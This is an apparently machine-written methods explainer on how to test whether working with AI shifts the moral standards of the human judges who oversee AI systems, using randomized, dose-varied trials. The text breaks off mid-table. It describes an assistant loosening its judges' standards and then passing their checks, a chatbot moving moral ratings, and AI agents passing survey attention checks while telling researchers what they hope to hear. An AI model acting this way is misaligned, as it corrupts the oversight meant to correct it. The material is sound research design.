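# Testing whether AI changes the values of its human judges: graded exposure, randomized encouragement and staggered starts

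## Why a change in human judges is hard to blame on AI

Developers of AI systems rely on human judges, or overseers, whose verdicts on a system's behaviour they use to train, approve or correct it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used training method, judges score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the developers then train the first model to give answers with high predicted scores. Other judges review a finished system before release. Automatic raters now do some of this work, but developers still need human verdicts to check the raters against, because an AI's conduct matches human values only if some humans endorse it on reflection.

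The arrangement depends on the judges' standards staying the same, or at least changing only for reasons the judges would accept. AI safety researchers have questioned this because machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and human moral judgement may share this weakness. People formed their moral judgement in a narrow range of situations, and AI may present them with new situations and very persuasive arguments faster than moral reflection can keep up. Without anyone intending harm, an assistant built to please its judges could loosen the standards by which they judge it, then pass their checks partly because those standards had loosened. Other researchers think the danger is smaller, because explicit reasoning has served people tolerably well in surroundings far from those in which it evolved, even where snap judgements go wrong. Experiments can test how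 much a year of work with AI changes a person's standards.

Value drift here means a lasting change in the standards a judge uses to reach verdicts, as distinct from a change in knowledge, skill or attention. Suppose an AI agent deletes a user's files without asking. A judge who marks the agent down only after learning that its command deletes files has gained knowledge, and a tired judge who overlooks the command has lost attention. A judge who sees and understands the deletion but minds it less than they would have a year ago has drifted. Drift is not necessarily corruption, and *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) argues that alignment should follow legitimate changes in people's moral reasoning while ignoring changes that come from inattention or bias. It also reports that predictions of people's moral preferences become less accurate over time, so a developer cannot rely on measuring those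 preferences once.

No published trial appears to have tested whether AI use causes value drift in overseers. Evidence about the method comes from trials on other AI users, such as doctors, office workers and students.

Suppose a laboratory employs 1,200 paid judges, who score a fixed set of cases from 0 to 100 for how acceptable an AI's conduct is. A year later, they score the same cases again, without AI help. These repeated cases are called anchor cases. The mean score rises from 52 in the first January to 57 in the next, so the judges now look more lenient towards AI. Most of them spent the year working with an AI assistant, and the laboratory wants to know whether the assistant caused the change.

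*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) gives a small example of a shift in human ratings. Researchers tuned an automatic evaluator to one wave of human ratings, then collected a second wave on newly selected AI-generated ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, an apparent gain. But the score of an unchanged control idea, rated in both waves, rose by 0.44 points. After the researchers corrected for that drift, no gain remained. The estimated difference was −0.16 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from −0.77 to 0.45. A single repeated idea is limited evidence. It was enough to reveal a shift in the ratings, but not to identify the cause.

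### Two possible verdicts, only one of them seen

Statisticians describe this difficulty using potential outcomes. Each judge has two possible mean scores at the end of the year: Y(1), the score after a year of AI use, and Y(0), the score after the same year without it. The effect of AI on that judge is Y(1) − Y(0). The laboratory can observe only one of these scores, because each judge either uses AI that year or doesn't.

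Take a judge who scored 50 in the first January and 58 in the second, after a year with the assistant. Here Y(1) is 58. If Y(0) would have been 50, AI accounts for the whole rise of 8 points. If it would have been 56, AI accounts for 2. If it would have been 61, the assistant actually held the judge's leniency back. With B for the score at the start, the observed change splits into two parts:

Y(1) − B = (Y(1) − Y(0)) + (Y(0) − B)

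The first part is the effect of AI. The second is background change, the change in verdicts that would have happened over the same period without the judge's own use of AI. It can come from news coverage of AI, new AI laws, revisions to the laboratory's guidelines, or the public getting used to machines doing things that once seemed alarming. If a judge becomes more lenient because colleagues have, that also counts as background change, even when AI changed the colleagues. Later sections treat such spillovers separately.

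Practice can also raise or lower the scores. Judges who see the cases a second time may remember them, or may use the scale with more confidence and give fewer extreme marks. This is a kind of background change, since it would happen without AI, but it is listed separately because the laboratory causes it by measuring. Practice can also depend on AI use, because a judge who gets through twice as many cases with an assistant has had twice the practice.

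A laboratory could instead compare judges who used the assistant a lot with judges who hardly used it, but the two groups may have differed from the start. This problem is called selection into AI use. Suppose the users average 61 at the end of the year and the non-users 53. If the users would have averaged 58 without the assistant, because they already liked the technology more, then AI caused only 3 of the 8 points, and the other 5 come from a difference that would have existed anyway. Adjusting for age, experience and January scores may shrink this error, but the laboratory cannot adjust for a disposition it never recorded.

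Finally, the membership of the pool changes. Suppose a pool with a mean of 52 consists of 300 strict judges who average 40 and 900 others who average 56. If the strict judges resign during the year, perhaps because they dislike where the work is going, and the laboratory replaces them with recruits who also average 56, the pool's mean rises to 56 even though no judge has changed a verdict. Turnover would then account for four of the five points.

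These influences can act at the same time and in opposite directions. A flat mean therefore doesn't rule out an effect of AI, because an equal and opposite background change could cancel it.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

Medicine offers a real but controversial before-and-after comparison. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked whether doctors who work with AI perform worse when it is off. Four Polish centres had introduced a tool that marks suspected polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. From late 2021 the tool switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers retrospectively compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with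 the tool in place to give the doctors time to get used to it.

Nineteen endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, carried out 795 procedures without AI assistance before AI was introduced and 648 afterward. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been before the introduction.

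In the notation above, 28.4% is B and 22.4% is Y(1). Nobody knows Y(0), the rate these doctors would have reached in early 2022 without the tool. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres filled the free capacity with patients from the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 before the tool was introduced to 1,382 after, over periods of about the same length. Budzyń and colleagues list this as a possible confounder, something that changed along with the exposure and may have affected the outcome on its own. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas to find. The count covers only diagnostic procedures, so the doctors' total workload may have grown by a smaller proportion, but the mix of patients could still have changed. The regression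 contained no measure of workload, and including one probably would not have helped much, because the surge and the tool reached all four centres within weeks of each other.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* lists seasonal variation and general time trends as other possible causes. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12.1 points, as one would expect if part of that high rate had been luck. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American gastroenterologists, thought some confounding probably remained after the adjustments and noted that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. However, the later group contained more men, in whom doctors find adenomas more often, and this difference should have raised the rate. The fall may well be real and due to AI, but the study's design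 cannot show how much of it each possible cause explains. In their reply to letters in the journal, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called the work hypothesis-generating.

One of those letters, by Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggested that doctors with a reliable aid may practise searching less and turn their attention to other parts of the job. If so, AI did cause the fall in detection rate, but the doctors' standards of good work stayed the same. A detection rate measures skill and attention, so a drop in it would not be value drift even if AI caused all of it.

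Follow-up work points the other way but is not much easier to interpret. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and after adjustment the last figure did not differ significantly from the first. The researchers concluded that the doctors had neither gained nor lost unaided skill.

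Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may occur and then fade. But their study also had no unexposed doctors. The inexperienced group's third phase came on average about 17 months after its first, long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss of skill caused by AI, as they acknowledge. They raise the same objection to *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), which found that detection without AI did not decline over three years at a single centre. When every doctor in a comparison has used the tool, neither a decline nor a steady detection rate is enough to tell whether AI affected their skill.

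### What a randomized comparison settles

Suppose the laboratory had tossed a coin for each judge in the first January, giving 600 of them the assistant and leaving the other 600 without it. Both groups start at an average of 52. A year later, the judges with the assistant average 57 and those without it average 55.

Assigning judges by coin flip makes the two groups alike on average in everything that precedes the assignment, including Y(0), the score each judge would reach without AI. The unexposed group's rise of 3 points therefore estimates how much the exposed group would have risen over the year without AI. The exposed group rose 5 points, so the estimated effect of AI is 2 points. The laboratory does not need to know what caused the background change. The effect of a scandal in the news or a new set of guidelines cancels out in the subtraction, however large it is, as long as it is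 the same in both groups. The effect of practice on the anchor cases also cancels out if both groups score them equally often, and selection does not bias the estimate because the judges did not choose their group.

The 2 points are the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference in outcome between the groups as assigned, whatever people then did. Judges who received the assistant and ignored it stay in the exposed group for the analysis, because dropping them would let people sort themselves again and reintroduce selection. But if strict judges resign more often when they have to work with AI, their departures alone will raise the exposed group's mean, and random assignment in January can't prevent that.

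*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a large comparison of this type in US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. Randomly selected facilities received polyp-detection devices, and the researchers assigned each control facility a random date to separate its before and after periods. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 control facilities. A before-and-after study of the equipped facilities alone would have reported a gain of 4.2 points. The 0.7-point fall at the control facilities had nothing to do with a facility's own devices, so the unadjusted difference between the two changes is 4.9 points. These results concern what doctors find with the devices available. They leave open whether the same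 doctors would find less without them, which is the question the Polish study raised.

### What it leaves unsolved

The comparison needs people who haven't been exposed to AI, and they are getting scarce. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News for *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* that the Veterans Health Administration decided after the trial to buy devices for all its facilities, which leaves no control group there for a longer study. Unexposed judges of AI systems are even harder to find. A laboratory can withhold an assistant at work, but its judges may use another one at home, and they spend their days reading what AI systems write. Budzyń and his co-authors note that in earlier randomized trials of AI in colonoscopy, the doctors who performed the control procedures may already have been affected by AI at other times. When both groups have had some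 exposure, subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effect of the exposure they share, along with the background change.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had people assess an AI system's answers under different procedures. Participants in both the control and intervention groups became more confident in the answers after doing research online, even when the answers were wrong. Comparing the groups can show which procedure works better, but it cannot reveal a change that both groups share, which in this case was the more worrying result.

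Some judges also don't follow their random assignment. If 360 of the 600 judges given the assistant use it, and 120 of the 600 not given it find one elsewhere, the groups differ in actual use by 40 percentage points instead of 100. The intention-to-treat effect of 2 points is still a sound estimate of what happens when a laboratory hands out assistants, but a poor estimate of what using one does to a judge. The effect on compliers, the judges who use AI only because of their assignment, could be much larger.

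Judges who are "exposed" to AI can use it in very different ways, so an average across them may not describe any one judge. One might have the assistant summarize a long transcript once a week, while another has it propose a score for every case and mostly agrees. In the Polish study, about 53% of colonoscopies after AI was introduced used it, while in the Norwegian study the doctors were meant to use it throughout the second phase. In the large American trial, according to GI & Hepatology News, about three-quarters of 124 surveyed endoscopists reported using the device in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies, but the researchers had no record of its use in individual procedures.

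A single comparison at one date also cannot show how an effect varies across judges, with the amount of AI help, or over time. An average shift of 2 points could mean that every judge shifted by 2 points, or that a tenth of them shifted by 20 and the rest not at all. The shift might appear only when AI helps with most of a judge's cases, or it might appear with light use and then level off. It might happen in the first week or build up over months, and it might or might not persist after the judge stops using AI. A laboratory considering a cap on AI help at half of all cases needs to know how scores vary with the amount of help, and one considering a month's break from AI for its judges needs to know how quickly, if at all, their old standards return.

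## Measuring whether judges' verdicts have changed

To answer any of these questions, the laboratory needs to quantify how far a judge's standards have moved. It has to decide how to do this before it hands out any assistants, because it can't collect baseline scores afterward.

### Anchor cases and the drift score

The first step is to choose the anchor cases. A few should describe conduct that is plainly fine or plainly unacceptable, to check that judges are still reading, but most should be ambiguous, because those are the cases where a changed standard changes the verdict. The laboratory could build its set the way Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) did in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They wrote 381 short proposals for experiments on volunteers and had 361 online raters score whether researchers should be allowed to run them. Each rater saw only some of the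 proposals, but all of them saw the same 15, so the team could check how well the whole pool agreed. The team then sorted the proposals by mean rating and kept those with the least disagreement. The laboratory should also use outside raters, so that its own judges first see the cases at the first measurement.

Judges then score the anchor cases at least twice, a few weeks apart, before anyone receives an assistant. The assistant can't have caused any change between these baselines, so they show how much scores shift with practice and how much they vary anyway. If a typical judge's average moves by 4 points between baselines, a 5-point change in one judge over the year is weak evidence of a real shift, although the average change across 600 judges could still be precise.

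The laboratory switches AI off during every measurement, because the score would otherwise partly reflect the assistant's judgment. A judge who remembers giving a case 50 may also give it 50 again to be consistent, which would hide a change. To detect this, the laboratory can mix the repeated anchor cases with fresh ones, drawn at random from the same reserve for each date, without telling judges which are which. If scores rise by 5 points on fresh cases and only 2 on repeated ones, judges' memory of their earlier scores is probably hiding part of the change.

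Judges know whether they have worked with an assistant, so the laboratory cannot blind them to that, but it can avoid telling them what change it expects. If judges also write down their reasons, the people who classify those reasons should not know which group the judge was in or when the judge wrote them.

Finally, the laboratory writes down its drift score before the trial starts. The drift score is a judge's mean change on the anchor cases:

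D = (1/K) × Σ (end score − baseline score)

The sum runs over all K anchor cases, and the baseline score for each case is the average of the judge's baseline scores for that case. A positive D means the judge has become more lenient. In the randomized comparison described earlier, D averaged 5 for judges with the assistant and 3 for those without it. Judges who resign before the last measurement have no drift score, so a difference in resignation rates between the two groups remains a problem.

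A mean can hide changes in opposite directions. If half the anchor cases concern agents that delete files and half concern agents that flatter users, a judge who becomes 10 points more lenient about deletion and 10 points stricter about flattery has a drift score of zero. The laboratory can score different kinds of conduct separately, but it should name them in advance. If it runs ten independent tests, one for each kind of conduct, at the usual 5% threshold, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed.

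### Knowledge, scale use and fatigue

The drift score measures changed verdicts, but a verdict can change while the judge's values stay the same. Factual check questions help detect a change in the judge's knowledge or attention. For example, they can ask whether the agent had permission to delete the files and whether the user could recover them. Judges should answer these questions after scoring the case, so that the questions don't influence the score by hinting at what matters. They should get them only on a random selection of cases, so that they don't start reading with the questions in mind.

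The laboratory can also write versions of some cases that give judges the facts, such as that the agent deleted 40 files, the user had not asked it to, and no backup exists. Judges then need no skill to find these facts. If scores rise by 5 points on ordinary transcripts but by 1 on these versions, most of the change comes from what judges notice or infer. If both rise by 5, misread facts are unlikely to explain the change. Judges' other beliefs can still affect their scores. Someone who learns over the year that such mistakes are hard to prevent may excuse them more readily, and it is debatable whether that is new knowledge or a lower standard.

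Judges may also start using the numbers differently. Survey researchers check for this with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions that everyone rates on the same scale. If two people give different ratings to the health of the same fictional patient, they probably mean different things by "good health". These vignettes are separate from the anchor cases and should concern something that AI use is unlikely to affect, such as whether a shop may refuse a late refund. If a judge's refund scores rise as much as the scores for AI conduct, the judge may be using the scale differently or may have become more lenient about everything. To help tell these apart, the laboratory can also ask questions that need no scale, such as whether an AI agent or a human assistant behaved worse when both did the same thing, or whether the judge would block a system's release.

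Educational testing has a long history with the same problem. Examiners who mark essays can become harsher or more generous over a marking season, which testing specialists call rater drift. Testing organisations slip essays with known marks into the pile and use statistical models to estimate each examiner's severity at different times. A simple version for the laboratory would be:

score = 50 + m + b × (a − 50) + e

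Here a is the acceptability score outside raters gave the case before the trial, m is the judge's leniency at that date, b is how widely the judge spreads the scores, and e is the remainder. A judge who avoids extreme marks has a b below 1, and a tired judge tends to have larger and more erratic values of e. Repeating a few cases within a session and varying their order between judges makes fatigue easier to detect.

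Spreading the anchor cases evenly around 50 largely prevents a change in a judge's caution from shifting the mean mark. Suppose instead that four anchor cases have acceptability scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and a judge who used to give exactly those marks becomes cautious, with b falling to 0.7. The marks become 22, 29, 36 and 43, and the mean rises by 7.5 points although m has stayed at zero. The laboratory must also keep each case's a fixed, because if it estimates a again at every date, a shift that all judges share will look like a change in the cases. Even a well-estimated rise in m describes only the pattern of the scores, so the laboratory still needs the factual questions and vignettes to interpret it.

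### When the mix of cases changes

Judges' standards can shift when the mix of cases changes, even if no one tries to influence them. Levari and colleagues wrote their proposals for an experiment in which 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals in a row. For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the others, that share began to fall after the 96th proposal and ended at about 4%. By the end, these students rejected ambiguous proposals more often than at the start, while the students with the steady mix did not.

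Levari and colleagues found the same pattern with threatening faces and with coloured dots. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. Telling participants that blue dots would become rarer did not stop this, nor did instructing them to stay consistent, even when they were paid for it, though the payment seems to have weakened the shift. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, participants called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

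This matters to a laboratory whose AI systems or working methods change during the year. If the systems improve and misconduct becomes rare, judges may grow stricter about borderline cases, which could hide any leniency the assistant caused. If an automatic filter takes over the routine cases and sends judges only the suspicious ones, they will see more misconduct and may become more lenient. That could produce the 5-point rise even if the assistant persuaded no one, although the evidence that judges shift in this direction comes only from judgments of dots. Randomization removes the problem if both groups see the same mix of cases, but not if the assistant clears the easy cases for one group, so the laboratory should record each group's mix and keep the two as similar as it can.

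Later work shows that the effect depends on feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of decisions about skin lesions, rarity made participants less inclined to report disease when they were told after each answer whether they were right. Without feedback, the shift went the other way, as in the ethics experiment, but was not statistically significant. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a paper on recognizing cancerous blood cells, also states that feedback can determine the direction of the shift. Judges of AI conduct rarely learn a correct answer, but a supervisor who regularly corrects their scores gives them similar feedback.

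The skin-lesion study also found that, with feedback, one block of cases affected decisions in the next. The mix of cases a judge saw during the week may therefore affect their verdicts in the measurement session. Opening each session with the same warm-up cases should reduce this effect, though nobody has established how many are needed. It is also unclear whether these shifts last long enough to count as value drift, because the students on the mock ethics board made all their decisions in one sitting.

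### A chatbot that moved moral ratings

There is some direct evidence that talking to an AI can change moral ratings. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 53 people in Hong Kong rated eight events, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each event, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the event again. For four events, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change the rating. For the other four, it discussed neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight events again.

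The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for a randomly chosen side if it was exactly 5. Ratings moved in the direction it argued for. Among the 47 people who returned, high ratings fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and 6.81 two weeks later. In the 26 people with low ratings to analyse, these rose from an average of 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Average ratings of the control events stayed between 5.3 and 5.6. The differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant, although the abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks.

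High ratings that fall and low ratings that rise are also what regression to the mean would produce. A rating partly reflects a person's stable view and partly chance, such as mood or a hasty reading. People who give unusually high ratings have, on average, had chance push them upward, and it is unlikely to push them as far the next time. If two measurements have the same mean and spread, the expected second score is:

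mean + r × (first score − mean)

where r is the correlation between the two measurements. With a mean of 52 and a correlation of 0.7, judges who scored 72 the first time will average about 66 the second time, even if none of them has changed.

The flat average for the control events does not rule this out, because high ratings could have fallen while low ones rose by as much. The study's overall index of persuasion has the same weakness. It counted movement in the chatbot's direction as positive for discussed events, which nearly always meant movement towards the middle of the scale. For control events, it counted only upward movement as positive, so regression from above and below would tend to cancel out.

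In their supplement, Teng and colleagues address regression to the mean by splitting the control events into those rated above 5 and those rated below. Right after the conversation, high ratings had fallen more for discussed events than for control events (p = 0.045), and low ratings had risen more (p = 0.008), while neither set of control ratings had changed significantly. That is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect. But someone who has just talked about cats for five minutes can easily repeat their earlier rating, while someone who has discussed the event has a reason to reconsider it, and a fresh rating can regress toward the mean. A control chatbot that discussed the same event without taking a side would have separated the effect of persuasion from that of reconsideration.

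The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Between the second rating and the follow-up, ratings of high-rated control events also fell (p = 0.005), which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean, while ratings of high-rated discussed events did not change significantly. The researchers treat the difference between these changes (p = 0.033) as a sign that persuasion lasted. But the difference arose because the control ratings fell towards those of the discussed events, narrowing the gap. A better test, which the supplement does not include, would compare the change from the first rating to the follow-up in discussed and control events that started equally high.

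Randomizing the chatbot's direction for every event would have avoided most of this trouble. The laboratory faces a similar problem if it wants to know whether strict judges loosen more than lenient ones. It can sort judges by their first baseline measurement and calculate their change from the second, so that chance errors that made a judge look strict do not also count as drift.

Ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved changed much less. They did not change significantly when the chatbot argued for leniency, and when it argued for strictness they rose significantly only at the two-week follow-up. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions targeted immorality and that punishment is a separate judgement. Participants may also have changed the number they attached to "immoral" more than they changed how seriously they took the act. The question about blocking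 a system's release would help the laboratory distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether good reasons cause drift

The Hong Kong chatbot was instructed to be polite and to raise considerations such as motive, foreseeable harm and whether the damage could be undone. People have good reason to consider these. In the same way, an assistant might persuade a judge that deleting files matters less when the user can restore them within a minute, and a year later the judge might still score such cases more leniently.

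On one view, this judge has drifted. The standard behind the verdicts has changed and the change has lasted, so developers who train a system on scores from both Januaries are mixing two standards. If the laboratory exempted changes that seemed reasonable, it would have to decide which reasons were good, and a laboratory with a product to release might accept weak ones.

On the other view, the judge always cared about harm to users and now better understands what that concern implies. The argument worked much as a new fact would, leaving the judge's deeper standard unchanged. If this change counts as drift, then the ideal judge is one who never learns from a discussion. Counting it as drift also fits badly with the aim of matching AI conduct to values that people endorse on reflection.

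The disagreement is largely about whether a "standard" means the rule a judge applies to cases or the concern behind the rule. The first meaning is more practical for measurement, because the laboratory can observe how judges score cases and separately report whether they endorse the change. But even sound reasons can mislead when someone selects them to reach a chosen result. The Hong Kong chatbot, for example, was to offer mitigating considerations to people who had judged an event harshly and aggravating ones to people who had judged it mildly. After the last measurement, the laboratory could show judges the best considerations on both sides, along with their old and new scores in random order, and ask which score they stand by. A judge who returns to the old score was probably moved by a one-sided selection. Keeping the new score is harder to interpret, because the judge may have learned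 something or may just be evaluating the changed standard by that same standard.

### Scores that an AI wrote

Average scores can also change because some judges have started submitting AI-written scores instead of their own. This is a particular risk if the laboratory recruits judges through online panels, or uses a panel of outsiders to estimate background change. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, distinguish participants who use AI for part of a task, such as wording or translation, from those who let an AI agent complete the whole study. Suppose people's own scores average 52 at both dates, while AI-written scores average 72. If the AI-written share grows from 5% to 30%, the overall mean rises from 53 to 58, and the panel looks more lenient although nobody in it has changed their mind.

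In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) flagged participants in a survey about drones and privacy who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. These participants answered six of nine multiple-choice questions significantly differently from the others. They were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less supportive of strict data rules. A researcher who repeated such a survey while AI use was growing might conclude that people had come to care less about privacy.

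However, the flagged participants did worse than the others on a comprehension question that current chatbots answered correctly, so some of them may have clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading. Judging by the flagging rates, about 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Xu and Malkin suspected 83.7% of participants in the basic survey of using AI, compared with 8% on Prolific. Some of the apparent effect of AI may therefore be a difference between the two platforms' users.

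Researchers disagree about how common AI-written answers are elsewhere. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that supported it. This ability would be especially damaging in a trial of value drift. Rothschild, Barari and three colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that completing a survey from a link is much easier than maintaining a credible account on a managed panel. Two of the five have worked for or advised Prolific.

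Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that outsiders cannot verify the result because Prolific has not shared its detection tool with them. Even if the low figure is right, it may not last. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) used agents running on a single powerful desktop computer to complete a survey for no more than the cost of electricity.

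False answers have already created the appearance of a large change in values. In opt-in surveys that the polling company YouGov ran for the Bible Society, the share of young adults in England and Wales who regularly went to church more than tripled between 2018 and 2024. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* compared this with the British Social Attitudes survey, which selects people at random and found a share of 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) recounts that YouGov later said apparently fraudulent responses had made its research flawed. Nobody has shown that AI wrote those responses. The episode is a good argument for having a randomly selected comparison sample, whether people or AI produce the false answers.

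Screening helps only partly. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three methods on a survey of 11,114 American adults. Before screening, 7% answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, a sign that they were not answering honestly. Removing people who made claims such as having visited the International Space Station cut the share to 1%, and a commercial screening service cut it to 2%. Keeping only people the researchers could match to a voter file raised the share to 12%, mainly because many honest people would not give their names.

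Rilla and colleagues found that no single check caught all nine of the AI-agent set-ups they tested, and that written answers separated agents from people best. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing text detectors did little better than chance against agents imitating a whole person, while a combination of behavioural clues did better. Both findings can hold because text that differs clearly between groups on average may still not identify an individual respondent. Even when Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave very poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

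A laboratory that employs its judges can supervise them directly, which is better than screening strangers. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* rates supervised and identity-checked settings as lower risk, so all 1,200 judges could score the anchor cases in a supervised room, on computers with no access to an assistant. If some have to work from home, the laboratory can log typing and pasting and ask them to explain some of their scores aloud, though recordings raise privacy concerns. The conditions must be the same in both groups because judges who have used an assistant all year are more likely to use one during the measurement. Their scores would then move towards the assistant's verdicts even if their own standards had not changed.

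## Assigning different amounts of AI exposure

Comparing judges who have an assistant with judges who don't combines very different amounts of help into a single number. To find out how drift scores depend on the amount, the laboratory can randomly assign judges to different doses. A dose is the amount or strength of AI exposure a judge is assigned, regardless of how the judge uses it.

### What to vary

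The laboratory could vary the hours judges spend with the assistant, the number of sessions, or the share of cases that come with AI help. It could also give every judge the same amount of help and vary a trait of the assistant, such as how readily it agrees with them. A laboratory considering a cap on the share of cases with AI help should vary that share, and one worried that the assistant flatters judges should vary how much it does so.

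The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology* (2014) assesses a method for drug trials, explained below. The opinion accepts any single quantity as a dose if its values can be ordered and the differences between them are meaningful. The share of assisted cases meets both conditions, since going from 25% to 50% adds 25 assisted cases per hundred. The labels "light", "moderate" and "heavy" use meet only the first, because we can't tell whether the step from light to moderate is as large as the step from moderate to heavy.

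Changing how much AI help judges get usually changes other amounts too. If judges work fixed hours, those with the most help may also get the most practice, because they can finish more cases. The laboratory can prevent this by giving everyone 100 cases a week, but then the judges with the most help will spend fewer hours on the job. It has to hold either hours or cases constant and record the other.

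### Four arms and a straight line

Suppose the laboratory randomly assigns 300 judges to each of four arms, which get AI help with 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% of their cases. Software picks the assisted cases at random, so that they are no easier than the rest. After a year, the mean drift scores in the four arms are 3.0, 3.8, 4.6 and 5.0 points. The simplest analysis fits a straight line:

D = α + β × dose + e

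D is a judge's drift score, and the dose runs from 0 to 1. α is the expected drift without AI help, β is the extra drift from having help with every case, and e is the difference between the judge's score and the line. The estimate of β is 1.97. If drift scores within each arm have a standard deviation of 10 points, its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is 0.78. The linear trend test is a test of whether β differs from zero. If β were zero, chance would produce a slope at least this steep, in either direction, about 1% of the time.

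A straight line can be badly wrong. Suppose the four means had been 3, 5, 6 and 3. The fitted slope would be −0.34, well within chance error, although the judges with help on half their cases drifted 3 points more than those without help. To look for a bend, the laboratory adds a squared term:

D = α + β₁ × dose + β₂ × dose² + e

A negative β₂ means that the curve flattens or turns down as the dose rises. For the means of 3, 5, 6 and 3, β₂ is −11.6 with a standard error of 2.6, so the bend is very clear. For the original means, which flatten only slightly, β₂ is −2.2 with the same standard error. In that case the laboratory has good evidence that more help brings more drift, but can't tell whether the curve is bent. It would need more than ten times as many judges to detect such a slight bend reliably.

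More arms also leave fewer judges in each. With two arms of 600, the difference between the arms has a standard error of 0.58 points. The standard error for the difference between any two arms rises to 0.82 with four arms of 300, and to 1.08 with seven arms of about 171. The trend test loses less precision because every judge contributes to the slope, but judges in the middle arms contribute less than those at the extremes. The four-arm trial would need about 2,200 judges to estimate the slope as precisely as a trial with 1,200 judges split between 0% and 100%, though it would also provide information about the doses in between.

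### Testing several curve shapes at once

If the laboratory looked at the four means and then picked the curve that fitted best, it would sometimes mistake chance variation for a pattern. Drug researchers face the same problem when they choose a dose, and many use MCP-Mod ("multiple comparison procedure and modelling"). They list a few plausible curves before the trial, test all of them while correcting for the number of tests, and estimate a curve only if at least one test is significant.

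Koenig, Krasnozhon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed MCP‐Mod for Pairwise Comparisons of Several Doses With a Control*, set out the calculation. Each candidate curve predicts a pattern of means across the arms. An arm's weight is proportional to its number of people multiplied by the gap between its predicted mean and the average prediction. The test statistic for a curve is:

T = Σ (weight × observed mean) / (s × √Σ(weight² / n))

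Here s is the standard deviation within arms and n is the number of people in an arm. The weights add up to zero, so a background change that raises every arm equally has no effect on T. The laboratory might choose three candidates: a straight line, a curve that rises quickly and levels off, and one that peaks at half of all cases and returns to its starting point. With 300 judges per arm, the weights are:

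| Share of cases with AI help | Mean drift score | Straight line | Levelling off | Peak at half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | −0.59 | −0.82 | −0.45 |
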